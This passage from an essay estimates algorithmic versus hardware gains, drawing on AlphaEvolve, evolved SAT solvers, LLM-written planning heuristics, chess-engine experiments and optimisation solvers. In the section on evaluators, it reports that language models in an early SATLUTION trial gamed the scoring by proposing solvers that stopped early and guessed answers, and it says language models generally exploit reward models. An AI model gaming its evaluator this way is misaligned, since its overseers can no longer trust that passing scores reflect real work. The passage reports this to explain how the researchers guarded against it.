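4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the new program on easy tests. If it does well, harder tests follow.
5. AlphaEvolve stores promising programs in the database and repeats the process. It favours high scores but also keeps some variety, so that the search does not spend all its time on variations of one idea.

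They used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for a large number of suggestions and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. To test whether step 5 mattered, they repeatedly asked for improvements to the original program without building on earlier improvements, and the results were clearly worse on both problems they tried. Using only a small model also gave worse results on the one problem where they tested it, so newer language models would probably do better than these.

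The method can spend around 100 hours of computing on each candidate. At that rate, a few thousand candidates would take several hundred thousand hours, though the easy tests remove many of them with little computing.

### AlphaEvolve and matrix multiplication

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices using 48 scalar multiplications. The school method takes 64, and Strassen's method, applied twice, takes 7 × 7 = 49.

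AlphaEvolve found the method with 48 multiplications by improving a search program. Finding such a method amounts to solving a large set of equations, and Novikov and colleagues started with a standard program that gradually adjusts numbers to reduce the error. Over 15 rounds of edits, AlphaEvolve added random noise and a penalty for numbers far from a whole or half number, and made several other changes. The evaluator scored each version of the program by the lowest number of multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. The evaluator also rounded the solutions to whole or half numbers, so that a method that only nearly worked would not count.

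Going from 49 to 48 multiplications saves 2 percent. The saving grows with size, because a program can treat a large matrix as a 4 × 4 grid of blocks and use the method again within each block. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, using it at six levels saves about 12 percent of the multiplications, or less than a fifth of a hardware doubling. For ordinary numbers there may be no saving, because AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers, which take more work to multiply. Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic soon published a 48-multiplication method that avoids complex numbers.

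Novikov and colleagues call their result the first improvement on Strassen's algorithm "in this setting" for 56 years. The qualification matters, because Shmuel Winograd had already published a method in 1968 that multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications. It uses the identity

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

The last two products each involve only one of the matrices, so the program can calculate them once and reuse them. But the identity requires a₂b₂ to equal b₂a₂, which is true of numbers but generally not of blocks, so Winograd's method cannot be repeated inside blocks to speed up larger multiplications. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications existed, and exclude them for this reason. DeepMind's earlier system AlphaTensor had reached 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic where every number is 0 or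 1. AlphaEvolve's result is new, but narrower than "beating a 56-year-old record" suggests.

The system also improved the best known methods for 13 other combinations of matrix sizes. The largest saving was in multiplying a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 7 matrix, which now takes 63 multiplications instead of 66. For two 3 × 3 matrices, the system only matched the best known count of 23.

On more than 50 open math problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent. Some of the improvements are tiny. On one problem posed by Paul Erdős, it lowered an upper bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In 11 dimensions, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one, one more than the previous record.

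### Savings in Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve also worked on software that Google already used. One task was to choose a machine for each new job in its data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while it still has spare processors, those processors sit idle. AlphaEvolve started from the rule in use and found a seven-line replacement. Let c be the fraction of a machine's free processing capacity that the job needs, and m the fraction of its free memory. The rule gives the machine a score of

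−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. The last two terms are best when c and m are equal. Take a job that needs 2 processors and 4 GB of memory. A machine with 10 processors and 20 GB free scores −2.4, while one with 4 processors and 40 GB free scores −5.8, because using it would leave a lot of memory with few processors to go with it.

Google tested the rule on recent data that AlphaEvolve had not used, then installed it everywhere. The rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing capacity. This is worth a great deal of money to Google, but it equals about a hundredth of a hardware doubling, or four to eleven days of chip improvement at the rates Yudkowsky quotes.

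The speed-ups to individual *kernels*, small programs that do the heavy calculations on a chip, were larger. One kernel used in training Gemini divides big matrices into tiles, and AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing tile sizes that made the kernel 23 percent faster on average than the rule experts had designed. The kernel is only one part of training, so total training time fell by 1 percent. Finding the rule took days, where engineers had previously needed months. AlphaEvolve also sped up an already optimised version of FlashAttention, another widely used kernel, by 32 percent for one particular model, which is still only 0.4 of a hardware doubling. AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary bits from a chip design, although Google's other design tools found the same problem independently.

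Others have since built open versions of AlphaEvolve. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another, which matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems and did better than OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine when all three had the same budget. The method therefore does not depend on Google's own models or software.

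### Evolved SAT solvers

AlphaEvolve's programs have at most hundreds of lines, far fewer than the best solvers for the satisfiability problem (SAT). In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tried to evolve a whole solver with a system called SATLUTION. They gave it five leading solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. One Claude language model planned changes and another wrote the code. After each round, 800 computers tested the new solver on the 400 problems from the 2024 competition, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem.

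After 70 rounds, SATLUTION's best three evolved solvers solved 347, 345 and 344 of the 2025 competition's problems, which SATLUTION had not used. The human-designed solver that had won the competition solved 334, and the runner-up solved 331.

Yu and colleagues ran these tests themselves, on different hardware from the competition's. The winner solved 7 more problems than the 327 it had solved in the competition, and the runner-up solved 10 more than its 321. The best evolved solver led the winner by 13 problems, so the algorithmic gain is real but not much larger than the gain from changing hardware.

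The search took a few weeks and cost $1,938 in language-model fees, plus about 90,000 processor-hours, which would cost $9,000 to $13,500 to rent. Yu and colleagues argue that this is much cheaper than several months of work by a team of experts. But the search started from solvers that already contained decades of expert work. The system also often struggled when left alone, so the researchers fixed difficult errors and, in later rounds, told it which ideas to pursue.

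Smaller experiments support the same conclusion. In *SolSearch*, Sheng and Huang (2025) used a language model to rewrite parts of solvers, improving the score of Z3, a widely used general-purpose solver, by 11 percent. The score is the average running time, counting each unsolved problem as twice the time limit.

### Planning heuristics written by language models

Language models can also write heuristics for classical planners. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used an even simpler procedure than AlphaEvolve's. They sent a language model the same request 25 times for each planning domain, tested the 25 heuristics on 99 small tasks, and kept the best. The model never saw the results, so it could not use them to improve the heuristics. They then tested the chosen heuristic on 90 new tasks, most of them much larger. The largest block-stacking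 task had 29 blocks in training and 488 in the test.

The table compares heuristics written by the language model DeepSeek-R1 with three others. FF's heuristic and the *additive heuristic* work in any domain. The additive heuristic estimates the cost of each part of the goal separately and adds the estimates. The learned heuristic comes from a statistical method that trains on each domain.

| Domain (90 tasks each) | FF, Python planner | Additive, C++ planner | Learned, C++ planner | DeepSeek-R1, Python planner |
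|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 24 | 44 | 72 | 66 |
| Making sandwiches | 17 | 29 | 31 | 22 |
| Painting floor tiles | 10 | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Running a lift | 74 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Planetary rovers | 28 | 33 | 37 | 32 |
| Sokoban | 31 | 33 | 38 | 30 |
| Tightening nuts | 30 | 30 | 73 | 70 |
| Delivering packages | 29 | 51 | 28 | 59 |
| Total | 243 | 324 | 371 | 373 |

DeepSeek-R1's heuristics solved 130 more tasks than the FF heuristic in the same Python planner. They also beat the additive heuristic, the best of six traditional heuristics in Fast Downward, even though Fast Downward is written in C++ and runs much faster. But these traditional heuristics contain no knowledge of any particular domain. DeepSeek-R1's heuristics tied with the learned heuristic, which does contain such knowledge.

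Finding the heuristics took very little money or computing time. All the language-model requests in the study cost about $7, with DeepSeek-R1's costing 77 cents per domain. Testing 25 heuristics on 99 tasks for up to five minutes each takes at most about 200 processor-hours per domain.

Most of the gain over FF came from tasks that involve stacking blocks, tightening nuts and delivering packages. Simple strategies always solve the first two kinds quickly. In Sokoban, where nobody knows such a strategy, the new heuristic solved one task fewer than FF's.

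### How long the discovered programs are

These searches found both short and long programs. The scheduling rule has seven lines. DeepSeek-R1's heuristic for stacking blocks is also short. It adds 1 for every block in the wrong place, plus 2 for each block on top of that block. The edits that led to the 48-multiplication method made AlphaEvolve's search program 150 lines longer. SATLUTION changed 12,774 lines of solver code, and its final solvers were more than 10,000 lines longer than the originals. Yu and colleagues say they could not measure what each change contributed because the changes are so entangled.

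The length of a discovered program seems to depend on how much of the work existing code already does. The scheduling rule and the planning heuristics are short because each fits into a large program that does everything else. They are also specialised. The scheduling rule suits Google's mix of jobs, and each domain needs its own planning heuristic, whereas FF's single heuristic covers all of them.

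The searches are not a fair test of premise 4, though. SATLUTION edited huge existing solvers, so it was unlikely to return a 600-line program like MiniSat. Language models are also trained on human code and probably produce the kinds of program that people write. Users can also select for simplicity. AlphaEvolve lets them score it as an extra goal, and Google preferred a short rule for its data centres to a neural network partly because engineers could understand and debug it.

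The results do give some support to the other half of premise 4, that large gains may come suddenly, but for a different reason. SATLUTION improved quickly in its first five to ten rounds and more slowly after that, and it passed the 2025 winner on the 2024 problems only at about round 50. It accumulated small improvements, much as human developers do, but in weeks instead of years. An automated search could therefore produce a rapid gain without finding a simple idea. So far, none of the gains with a clear hardware equivalent has reached one doubling.

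### Why the evaluator has to be cheap and reliable

An evolutionary search has to score every candidate, so the time and computing power each evaluation takes limit how many it can try. Each of SATLUTION's rounds took about an hour and a half on 800 computers. If evaluation had taken a month per round, 70 rounds would have lasted almost six years. This is a serious constraint on automating AI research, where testing an idea properly may require training a large model. Novikov and colleagues also exclude any task that needs experiments done by hand.

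A search will also exploit an evaluator's mistakes, as language models do with reward models. In an early trial of SATLUTION without fixed rules, the language models proposed solvers that stopped early and guessed that a formula had a solution. Of 20 rounds, 7 failed and 8 made the solver significantly worse. Yu and colleagues then required solvers to back each answer with either a solution, which a program checks, or a proof that none exists, which a separate program verifies. They also hid the competition's official score until after round 33, so that the system would improve the solver in general instead of finding tricks to raise that score.

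Other projects avoided the problem by limiting what the evolved code could do. Google's scheduling rule only ranks machines that can already run the job. A planning heuristic only guides the search for a valid plan, so it did little harm that 8.5 percent of DeepSeek-R1's heuristics crashed on every training task. Edits to FlashAttention could have changed the answer, so AlphaEvolve compared outputs on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* sets the same standard for new mathematics, requiring either a proof that a computer can check or an expert to certify the result.

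Writing the evaluator can be hard. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They had to discover some of their requirements by seeing what the search produced when those requirements were missing.

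## Separating algorithmic gains from hardware gains: computer chess

Human programmers have been improving algorithms for far longer than language models have. Their progress is unusually well documented in chess, because rating lists go back to the 1980s and many old programs still run. Yudkowsky claims that a modern chess program on a ten-year-old computer beats a ten-year-old program on a modern computer. To test this, researchers have to run old and new programs on both old and new machines, or slow down a modern machine to imitate an old one.

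### The crossed comparison

In chess, the result that both programs must reach is a playing strength r. If C_old(r) and C_new(r) are the amounts of compute they need for it, the compute-equivalent gain is

G(r) = C_old(r) / C_new(r)

The invented ratings below show how much G can depend on the reference level r. The old program gains 50 points from each doubling of compute, and the new one gains 75. The new machine is 1,024 times faster than the old one, which is ten doublings.

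| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| New program | 2,300 | 3,050 |

On the old machine, the new program is 300 points stronger than the old one. It can match the old program with four fewer doublings of compute, or a sixteenth as much. On the new machine, the old program is 550 points weaker and needs eleven more doublings, or 2,048 times the compute, to match the new one. For the same two programs, the compute-equivalent gain is therefore 16 at a strength of 2,000 and 2,048 at a strength of 3,050.

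Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed these two matches in July 2021, in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, and offered up to $10,000 to anyone who ran them well. He wanted to divide progress between better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. In the table, better software adds 300 points on the old machine, and bigger computers add 500 points to the old program. The other 250 points of the 1,050-point total gain appear only when both change, and they correspond to software that is better adapted to bigger computers. If progress is divided only between software and hardware, software's share is 29 percent when those 250 points are credited to hardware and 52 percent when they are credited to software.

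The first match measures progress at the task the old program was built for. It may understate that progress, because programmers stop improving software for slow machines. The second match also includes gains from adapting software to bigger computers. Christiano cared about the difference because he wanted to predict what a huge increase in software research would achieve, and the gains from adaptation depend on having those computers.

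### What rating lists can and cannot separate

On the Elo scale, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A 70-point rating lead gives an expected score of 60 percent, a 200-point lead 76 percent, and a 400-point lead 91 percent. Only rating differences within one pool of players are meaningful. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) warns that 1,800 points on a list of chess programs is not the same as 1,800 among humans, so any claim that a program plays at a particular champion's level is approximate.

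Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, fitted a line through the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Ten times more compute was associated with 242 more rating points, and differences in compute accounted for 88 percent of the variation in ratings. They attribute the other 12 percent to other factors, such as algorithmic improvement independent of compute.

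Algorithms could have contributed more than 12 percent. Programs and computers both improved over those six decades, so a line fitted to compute alone also includes some of the effect of better programs. In the invented table, comparing only the top left and bottom right entries gives 105 points per doubling of compute, although neither program gains more than 75. Adding a measure of software quality to the analysis might not help much. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) illustrates the difficulty using US data on productivity and the number of researchers, which rose so closely together that 67 yearly observations are about as informative as three for separating two effects.

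Rating lists occasionally provide a rough crossed comparison by accident. In 2008 the best rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list jumped by about four years' worth of normal progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* explains that the association had started using a faster computer with more memory just as a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Katja Grace compared the jump with those on two other lists that had kept their hardware. Those jumps were smaller by roughly 120 points, which is about what the average program on the Swedish list gained at the time. The new program and the new computer had therefore both contributed a large part of the jump.

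### A modern program on 1990s hardware

LessWrong forum user hippke had already run something close to Christiano's first match. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (August 2020), hippke limited how many positions Stockfish 8, a leading 2016 program without a neural network, could examine. Stockfish then played about 10,000 matches against slower copies of itself and older programs. hippke then used old benchmarks to work out which year's computers could examine that many positions.

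Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's rating of about 2,850 at the speed of a 100 MHz 486, a desktop processor from 1994. In 1997, Deep Blue needed a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips to beat him. hippke estimated the modern program's advantage at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute. The advantage was smaller on the slower computers of the 1980s, which could do very little with any algorithm.

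The first estimate relied on general measures of processor speed. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, published in July 2021, hippke instead used reports of how many positions per second Stockfish examined on actual old machines. The revised estimate is that Stockfish could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1997 home computer. Ordinary programs on home computers reached that level in about 2006, so the revised advantage is about ten years at most.

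The 1997 date is uncertain, and hippke allows for an error of "a factor of a few" in matching speeds to years. The same data could support an earlier date. Stockfish 8 appears to need about 80,000 positions per move to reach a rating of 2,850. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 could examine 6,200 a second, so it would have needed about 13 seconds per move, well within the few minutes that a classical tournament game allows.

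The experiment is more informative about how the value of compute changes with strength. Each row below gives Stockfish 8 a sixteenth of the compute in the row above:

| Positions per move | Rating | Average loss per halving of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3,302 | |
| 1.09 million | 3,205 | 24 |
| 68,300 | 2,802 | 101 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 225 |

A software improvement worth 100 points equals about four doublings of hardware at the top of this table, one in the middle and less than half of one at the bottom. So even an improvement that adds the same number of points at every level has a compute-equivalent gain that rises steeply with the reference level.

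Part of the flattening probably occurs because strong programs draw most of their games from the normal starting position, which leaves little room for extra compute to improve results. The flattening also depends on the program. In data that hippke later added for Houdini 3, a rival from 2013, the gain per doubling fell below 70 points only above 4 million positions per move, compared with around 1 million for Stockfish 8. Stockfish's developers test most changes in very fast games, which may make it unusually good at low compute. The losses may also be somewhat overstated throughout, because games between copies of one program tend to exaggerate differences in strength.

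### Old programs on modern hardware

hippke tried the second match in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, starting with Rebel 6, a strong program from the 1990s. On a modern computer, it lost all 1,000 games against a 2021 version of Stockfish. Their published ratings were 1,129 points apart, with Rebel's measured on a 90 MHz Pentium. At that gap, the Elo formula predicts only about three draws in 1,000 games, and hippke expected even fewer. A match without a single draw therefore cannot distinguish a gap of 1,200 points from one of 2,000, and it gives no figure for the compute Rebel would have needed. Slowing Stockfish until the games were even would have produced a figure, but at a much lower reference level.

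The next attempt compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the newer one. Over the same eight years, the top speed of processors costing less than $1,000 rose from 10 million to 78 million positions a second, or about 8 times. Software therefore gained about five doublings, compared with three for hardware. Stockfish 3 would still have needed four times as much compute as the 2021 processor provided, which agrees with Yudkowsky's claim, though over a slightly shorter period.

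hippke also divided the progress in rating points. Eight times more compute raised Stockfish 3 by 189 points. The gap between the two versions was 631 points in the Stockfish team's own tests, where versions of the program play each other, but only 379 on CCRL, a rating list that covers many programs. hippke concluded that compute explained 30 to 50 percent of the gain and algorithms the other 50 to 70 percent.

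That calculation probably overstates hardware's share. Both gaps compare the two versions on comparable hardware, so they leave out the gain from faster computers. Going from the old version on the old processor to the new version on the new one adds 189 points to whichever gap is used. Hardware's share is then 189 out of 568 points, or a third, and it falls to 23 percent with the inflated gap. This calculation changes the hardware first, so it counts all the gain from adaptation as part of software's share.

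All the games lasted 30 seconds or less, and hippke assumed without testing that the results would hold for longer ones. The flattening in the previous table is a reason to be cautious about that assumption. Other influences seemed small. Large tables of solved endgames added about 50 points, and extra memory added only a few.

Later tests used bigger handicaps. In the TalkChess forum discussion *The future of computer chess*, Rom77 (2025) pointed to a match between Fruit 2.1, a strong program from 2005, and an April 2020 version of Stockfish, which did not yet have a neural network. Both ran on one processor core of the same type, but Fruit had 1,000 times as much time. According to the other participants, Stockfish crushed Fruit. One of them, syzygy, estimated that a single core had become less than ten times faster over those fifteen years. By that estimate, Fruit on a 2020 computer would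 have been much weaker than Stockfish on a 2005 one. Stockfish had to move extremely fast, however, so it played below its best level.

In *Stockfish 1 with 12 threads and 2 hours vs Stockfish 17.1*, Omnius8472 (2025) played Stockfish 1.9.1, from 2011, against Stockfish 17.1. The old version had two hours for the game and the new one had one minute, but the old version lost. A single game is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the larger tests.

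### Current engines and the compute behind them

In *Can a phone beat Magnus Carlsen at chess?* (Chess Engines Diary, 2025), a hobbyist called EvilNalu looked for the slowest hardware on which a current program could still play like a world champion. EvilNalu ran Stockfish 17.1, which evaluates positions with a small neural network, on a cheap single-board computer and gave it much less time than its opponent, Stockfish 1.0 from 2008. The older program examined about 1.8 million positions a second in long games. EvilNalu estimated its strength at 2,850 by comparing it with another program that had drawn a match with the world champion Vladimir Kramnik in 2002.

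With time for the equivalent of 50 positions a second, Stockfish 17.1 scored 36 out of 100. With 100 positions a second it scored 59.5, which suggests a strength of about 2,900, give or take 55 points for chance alone. The two programs would therefore be about equal if the new one examined 75 positions a second, 24,000 times fewer than the old one.

This figure overstates the gain in compute, because evaluating each position with a neural network takes more computation. On EvilNalu's machines, Stockfish 17.1 examined about 35 percent as many positions per second as Stockfish 6. If the same ratio applies to Stockfish 1.0, the compute-equivalent gain is about 8,000-fold, or thirteen doublings in 17 years. That is far more than hippke found for Stockfish 8 at a similar strength. EvilNalu thought a 286, a processor from the 1980s, might manage 100 positions a second, but it would not have enough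 memory for the network.

The gain also leaves out the compute that developers used before the game. According to the release notes for Stockfish 19, the 2026 version, its developers trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, which they had scored with a larger network from another program, Leela. Nobody could have done this much computation in 1995. Christiano had asked experimenters to exclude knowledge from such large computations, or at least to measure its effect, because such knowledge makes human research look more productive than it was. Stockfish 8 is a fairer choice by this standard, although its developers also used many fast computers to test their changes.

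Progress has continued since then. Stockfish's developers say that upgrading from version 14 to version 17 lets users analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality, which is more than two and a half doublings of speed. Version 19 is up to 44 points stronger than version 18. If version 18 gains only 14 points from a doubling of compute, as Stockfish 8 did at the top of its range, a 44-point gain equals about three doublings of compute.

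Programmers disagree about whether such gains count as software progress. In the TalkChess discussion, mclane (2025) argued that a real algorithmic advance should work on a chess computer from the early 1990s, with 64 kilobytes for the program and 8 kilobytes of working memory. An advance that did not fit might be hardware progress. Another participant, syzygy, replied that by this reasoning there had been no software progress since 1948. Chris Whittington, who wrote chess programs in the 1980s, expected modern Stockfish to win under 1990s constraints, but thought that most of its methods became possible only through more memory and speed. For example, Stockfish collects statistics about promising moves in the first milliseconds of a search, which is useful only if the search is fast enough to collect a lot of them.

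Whittington was describing Christiano's third source. The Fruit match limits how much that source can explain after 2005, because both programs ran on the same processor and syzygy says the 2020 Stockfish runs well within the memory of a 2005 computer. Some modern programs are also very small. Rom77 mentions ice4, which fits in 4,096 bytes and has a CCRL rating of 3,151. It is good evidence that a strong chess program can be short, but little evidence of how easily somebody could have found it in 1995.

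### Old strength and modern strength

For chess at 1990s playing strength, hardware seems to have contributed more than software, at least up to Stockfish 8. In hippke's list, speed rises about 11,500 times, from 6,200 positions a second on the 1995 Pentium to 71 million on a 2021 desktop processor. Stockfish 8 reduced the computation needed to play at Kasparov's level by a factor of 100 to 1,000. When hippke compared it with Fritz, the program that won the 1995 world computer championship, the reduction was only about 50 times.

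Old programs may never reach modern strength, however much compute they get. Fruit could not match Stockfish even with 1,000 times more time, and each further doubling is likely to help it less. If Fruit's rating levels off below Stockfish's, no amount of compute is enough and the compute-equivalent gain is infinite. Two researchers who agree on the result of every game can therefore reach different conclusions, one that hardware mattered several times more and the other that software mattered far more.

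The choice of program matters at the lower level too. Stockfish's developers tune it for modern machines, and lkaufman (2020), in *what is the oldest hardware when engines at GM level?*, noted that its rival Komodo was stronger in searches of less than about ten plies. Christiano had asked for whichever modern program worked best on tiny computers. Stockfish 8 may not be that program, so hippke's figures are probably a lower limit on what software could do for a 1990s machine. EvilNalu's much larger gain shows that this limit can be raised considerably.

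Premise 5 holds that an algorithmic gain can exceed the hardware gain over the same period. The playing strength at which to test it depends on how good the planner's plans must be. If old methods already produce good enough plans, new software saves money and competes directly with cheaper chips. If the plans must be better than any found before, the relevant comparison is the one at modern strength, where chess supports the premise over periods of eight to fifteen years.

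### Rewriting the same calculation for the machine

Some of chess programmers' work is making the same calculations run faster on a particular processor. Stockfish 19, for example, detects the processor's features and runs code written for them. Such gains can be large when the original code is inefficient. In *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*, John Wentworth multiplied two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, first with three simple loops in Python and then with the NumPy library. The loops took more than two minutes, while NumPy took 40 milliseconds, over 3,000 times less.

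Schardl (2023), in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication*, breaks down a similar speed-up for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns:

| Version | Seconds | Total speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 | 9 |
| C | 1,156 | 18 |
| C, with the loops in a different order | 178 | 118 |
| The same, with the compiler's optimisation switched on | 55 | 385 |

All five versions perform the same 69 billion multiplications. Python spends most of its time working out what each instruction means, which a C compiler does once in advance. Changing the order of the loops makes the program read numbers that sit next to each other in memory, so the processor spends less time waiting for them.

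Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There's plenty of room at the Top*, took the same example much further. A slide by the computer scientist John Hennessy (2020) summarises their result as a 63,000-fold speed-up on an 18-core processor. The speed-up comes from switching to C (about 50 times), using all the cores (about 7 times), arranging the work to suit the memory (about 20 times) and using instructions that process several numbers at once (about 9 times).

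Whether this is algorithmic progress depends on what counts as an elementary operation. If only multiplications count, there was no progress. If every processor instruction counts, switching to C was progress, but much of the gain from reordering the loops was not. If we measure time on a fixed machine, everything counts as progress except using more cores, which is extra hardware unless the machine's other cores would have sat idle. Wentworth uses the broadest definition because inefficient code is common and fixing it is valuable. Leiserson and colleagues list software, algorithms and hardware as separate sources of performance.

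For forecasting, it makes sense to count these gains separately, because they have a ceiling. Schardl's last version in the table runs at 0.3 percent of the machine's peak speed, so rewriting the same arithmetic could make it at most about 330 times faster. There is no such ceiling on the gain from an algorithm whose work grows more slowly with the size of the problem. Wentworth describes a translation program that checked every pair of French and English words against every sentence. Checking only the pairs that occur in each sentence cut the work from 90 trillion steps to 10 million, and the saving would have been larger with a larger vocabulary.

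A machine-specific gain also depends on how inefficient the original program was. Nobody writes a competitive chess program in plain Python, so chess programmers cannot get a 63,000-fold speedup this way. hippke ran Stockfish 8 on slow settings without rewriting it for old processors, and guessed that a rewrite would have gained another factor of a few.

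## Measured gains in linear, integer and logical problem solvers

A *solver* accepts any goal and rules that the user can write in a standard mathematical form, whereas a chess program can pursue only one goal. Companies use solvers to plan flights, factories and power supplies. Many solvers from the 1990s still run, so researchers have compared them with new ones on the same problems. Their estimates of the algorithmic gain range from a factor of 9 to more than a million, and much of that variation comes from differences in how they measured it.

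### A factory schedule in three forms

A *linear program* asks for the quantities that maximise or minimise one weighted sum while other weighted sums stay within limits. Suppose a factory makes two products. A batch of A takes 3 hours on a machine and 1 hour of inspection, and earns a profit of 5. A batch of B takes 2 hours on the machine and 2 hours of inspection, and earns 4. The machine runs for 12 hours a day and the inspector works for 6. With x batches of A and y of B, the schedule is the solution to:

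- maximise 5x + 4y
- machine: 3x + 2y ≤ 12
- inspector: x + 2y ≤ 6
- x and y are at least zero

The best schedule is 3 batches of A and 1.5 of B, with a profit of 21. Adding 1.5 times the machine limit to 0.5 times the inspector limit gives 5x + 4y ≤ 21, which proves that no schedule earns more. Economists read these multipliers as prices because another machine hour would add 1.5 to the profit and another inspection hour would add 0.5.

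A *mixed-integer program* also requires some quantities to be whole numbers. If the factory cannot make half a batch, its best schedule is 4 batches of A and none of B, which earns 20. Rounding the earlier answer down to 3 and 1 would earn only 19.

In *Boolean satisfiability* (SAT), every variable is true or false, and every rule is a *clause*, a list of statements at least one of which must be true. For example, the rule "if job A runs in the morning, so does job B" becomes the clause "job A does not run in the morning, or job B does". A SAT problem can also be written as an integer program in which each variable is 0 or 1, but specialised SAT solvers usually handle it better.

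### How linear and integer solvers save work

George Dantzig's 1947 *simplex method* starts the factory problem at the corner where nothing is made, moves to the corner with 4 batches of A, which earns a profit of 20, and then moves to the best schedule. It stops there because the only other neighbouring corner, 3 batches of B, earns 12. Bixby (2015) reports in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* that the first linear program solved this way had 77 variables and took 120 person-days.

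*Interior-point methods* move through the middle of the region instead. Narendra Karmarkar published the first practical one in 1984. Each step requires solving a large set of equations, but these methods need few steps and are often faster on large problems. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that no simple rule predicts which method will be faster, so commercial solvers include several and sometimes run them at the same time.

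Most integer programming solvers use branch and bound, which divides the search space into parts and solves a linear program to bound the objective value in each. Several techniques reduce the number of parts.

*Presolving* simplifies the problem before the search starts. Bixby gives the example of maximising x + y when 2x + 2y ≤ 1 and both variables are whole numbers, possibly negative. Their sum must also be whole, so it can be at most 0. If fractions are allowed, the sum can reach ½, and it still can after any number of splits because one variable can rise while the other falls, so branch and bound never finishes. A customer's problem with this flaw had only 51 variables, but the solver had made no progress after 1.4 days and 32 million parts. Presolving removes the difficulty by dividing the constraint by 2 and rounding the limit down to 0.

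*Cutting planes*, the extra constraints that solvers derive automatically, exclude fractional plans but no whole-number ones. Adding the factory's two limits gives 4x + 4y ≤ 18, or x + y ≤ 4.5. Since x and y are whole numbers, x + y can be at most 4. With this constraint, the best linear solution is 4 batches of A and none of B. Both numbers are whole, so the solver doesn't need to split the problem.

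The *dual simplex method* can re-solve a problem with little computation after such a constraint is added. The old solution of 3 and 1.5 violates the new constraint, but the solver keeps that solution's dual values as a starting point and repairs the violation, which takes one step here. Branch and bound also adds one constraint at a time, so a solver can reuse earlier work in this way at every split.

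These techniques support each other. Bixby describes a supply-chain problem on which the 1997 version of CPLEX, a commercial solver, examined 489,870 parts. The 2007 version added 215 cutting planes and examined 12 parts.

Many of the ideas were old by then. Ralph Gomory published general methods for deriving cutting planes in 1958 and 1960, yet Bixby says that commercial solvers relied on good branch and bound until 1998. His chart of CPLEX's progress labels that year's jump "Mined Theoretical Backlog". Huang and colleagues cite a 2007 test in which Bixby and Edward Rothberg switched off one kind of cutting plane at a time. Removing one of Gomory's reduced performance the most, although it was the oldest kind. This history fits half of premise 4, because the gain was sudden but came from programmers combining many known ideas rather than from a simple new one.

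### Clause learning on a small formula

SAT solvers made a similar jump with *conflict-driven clause learning*. Suppose six jobs, A to F, each run in the morning or the afternoon, under these rules:

1. If A is in the morning, so is B.
2. If A is in the morning, so is C.
3. B and C are not both in the morning.
4. A or E, or both, are in the morning.
5. D and E are not both in the morning.

The solver tries putting F in the morning, which forces no other placement. It then tries putting D in the morning too. Rule 5 puts E in the afternoon, rule 4 puts A in the morning, and rules 1 and 2 put B and C in the morning, which breaks rule 3.

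An older solver would change its last guess and carry on, but a clause-learning solver first finds the cause of the failure. Rules 1 and 2 had put both B and C in the morning, but only because A was in the morning. The guesses about D and F did not contribute to the failure. The solver therefore adds a new rule, "A is in the afternoon", and drops both guesses. Rule 4 now puts E in the morning and rule 5 puts D in the afternoon. The solver can then complete the schedule by putting B, C and F in the afternoon.

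The new rule is more useful than a record that D cannot be in the morning, because it stays true whatever happens to the other jobs. In a larger schedule, a solver without learning could run into the same clash up to a million times while changing twenty unrelated jobs such as F.

Grasp, a solver from 1996, introduced the method. Solvers spend most of their time finding the consequences of each guess, and Chaff, from 2001, added a faster way to do this. It also added a better way to choose the next guess. Later solvers simplify the formula before and during the search.

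### The 43-million-fold speed-up

The most quoted figure for algorithmic progress comes from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. According to a US federal report quoted on John D. Cook's blog, a production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003. Of this roughly 43-million-fold speedup, faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

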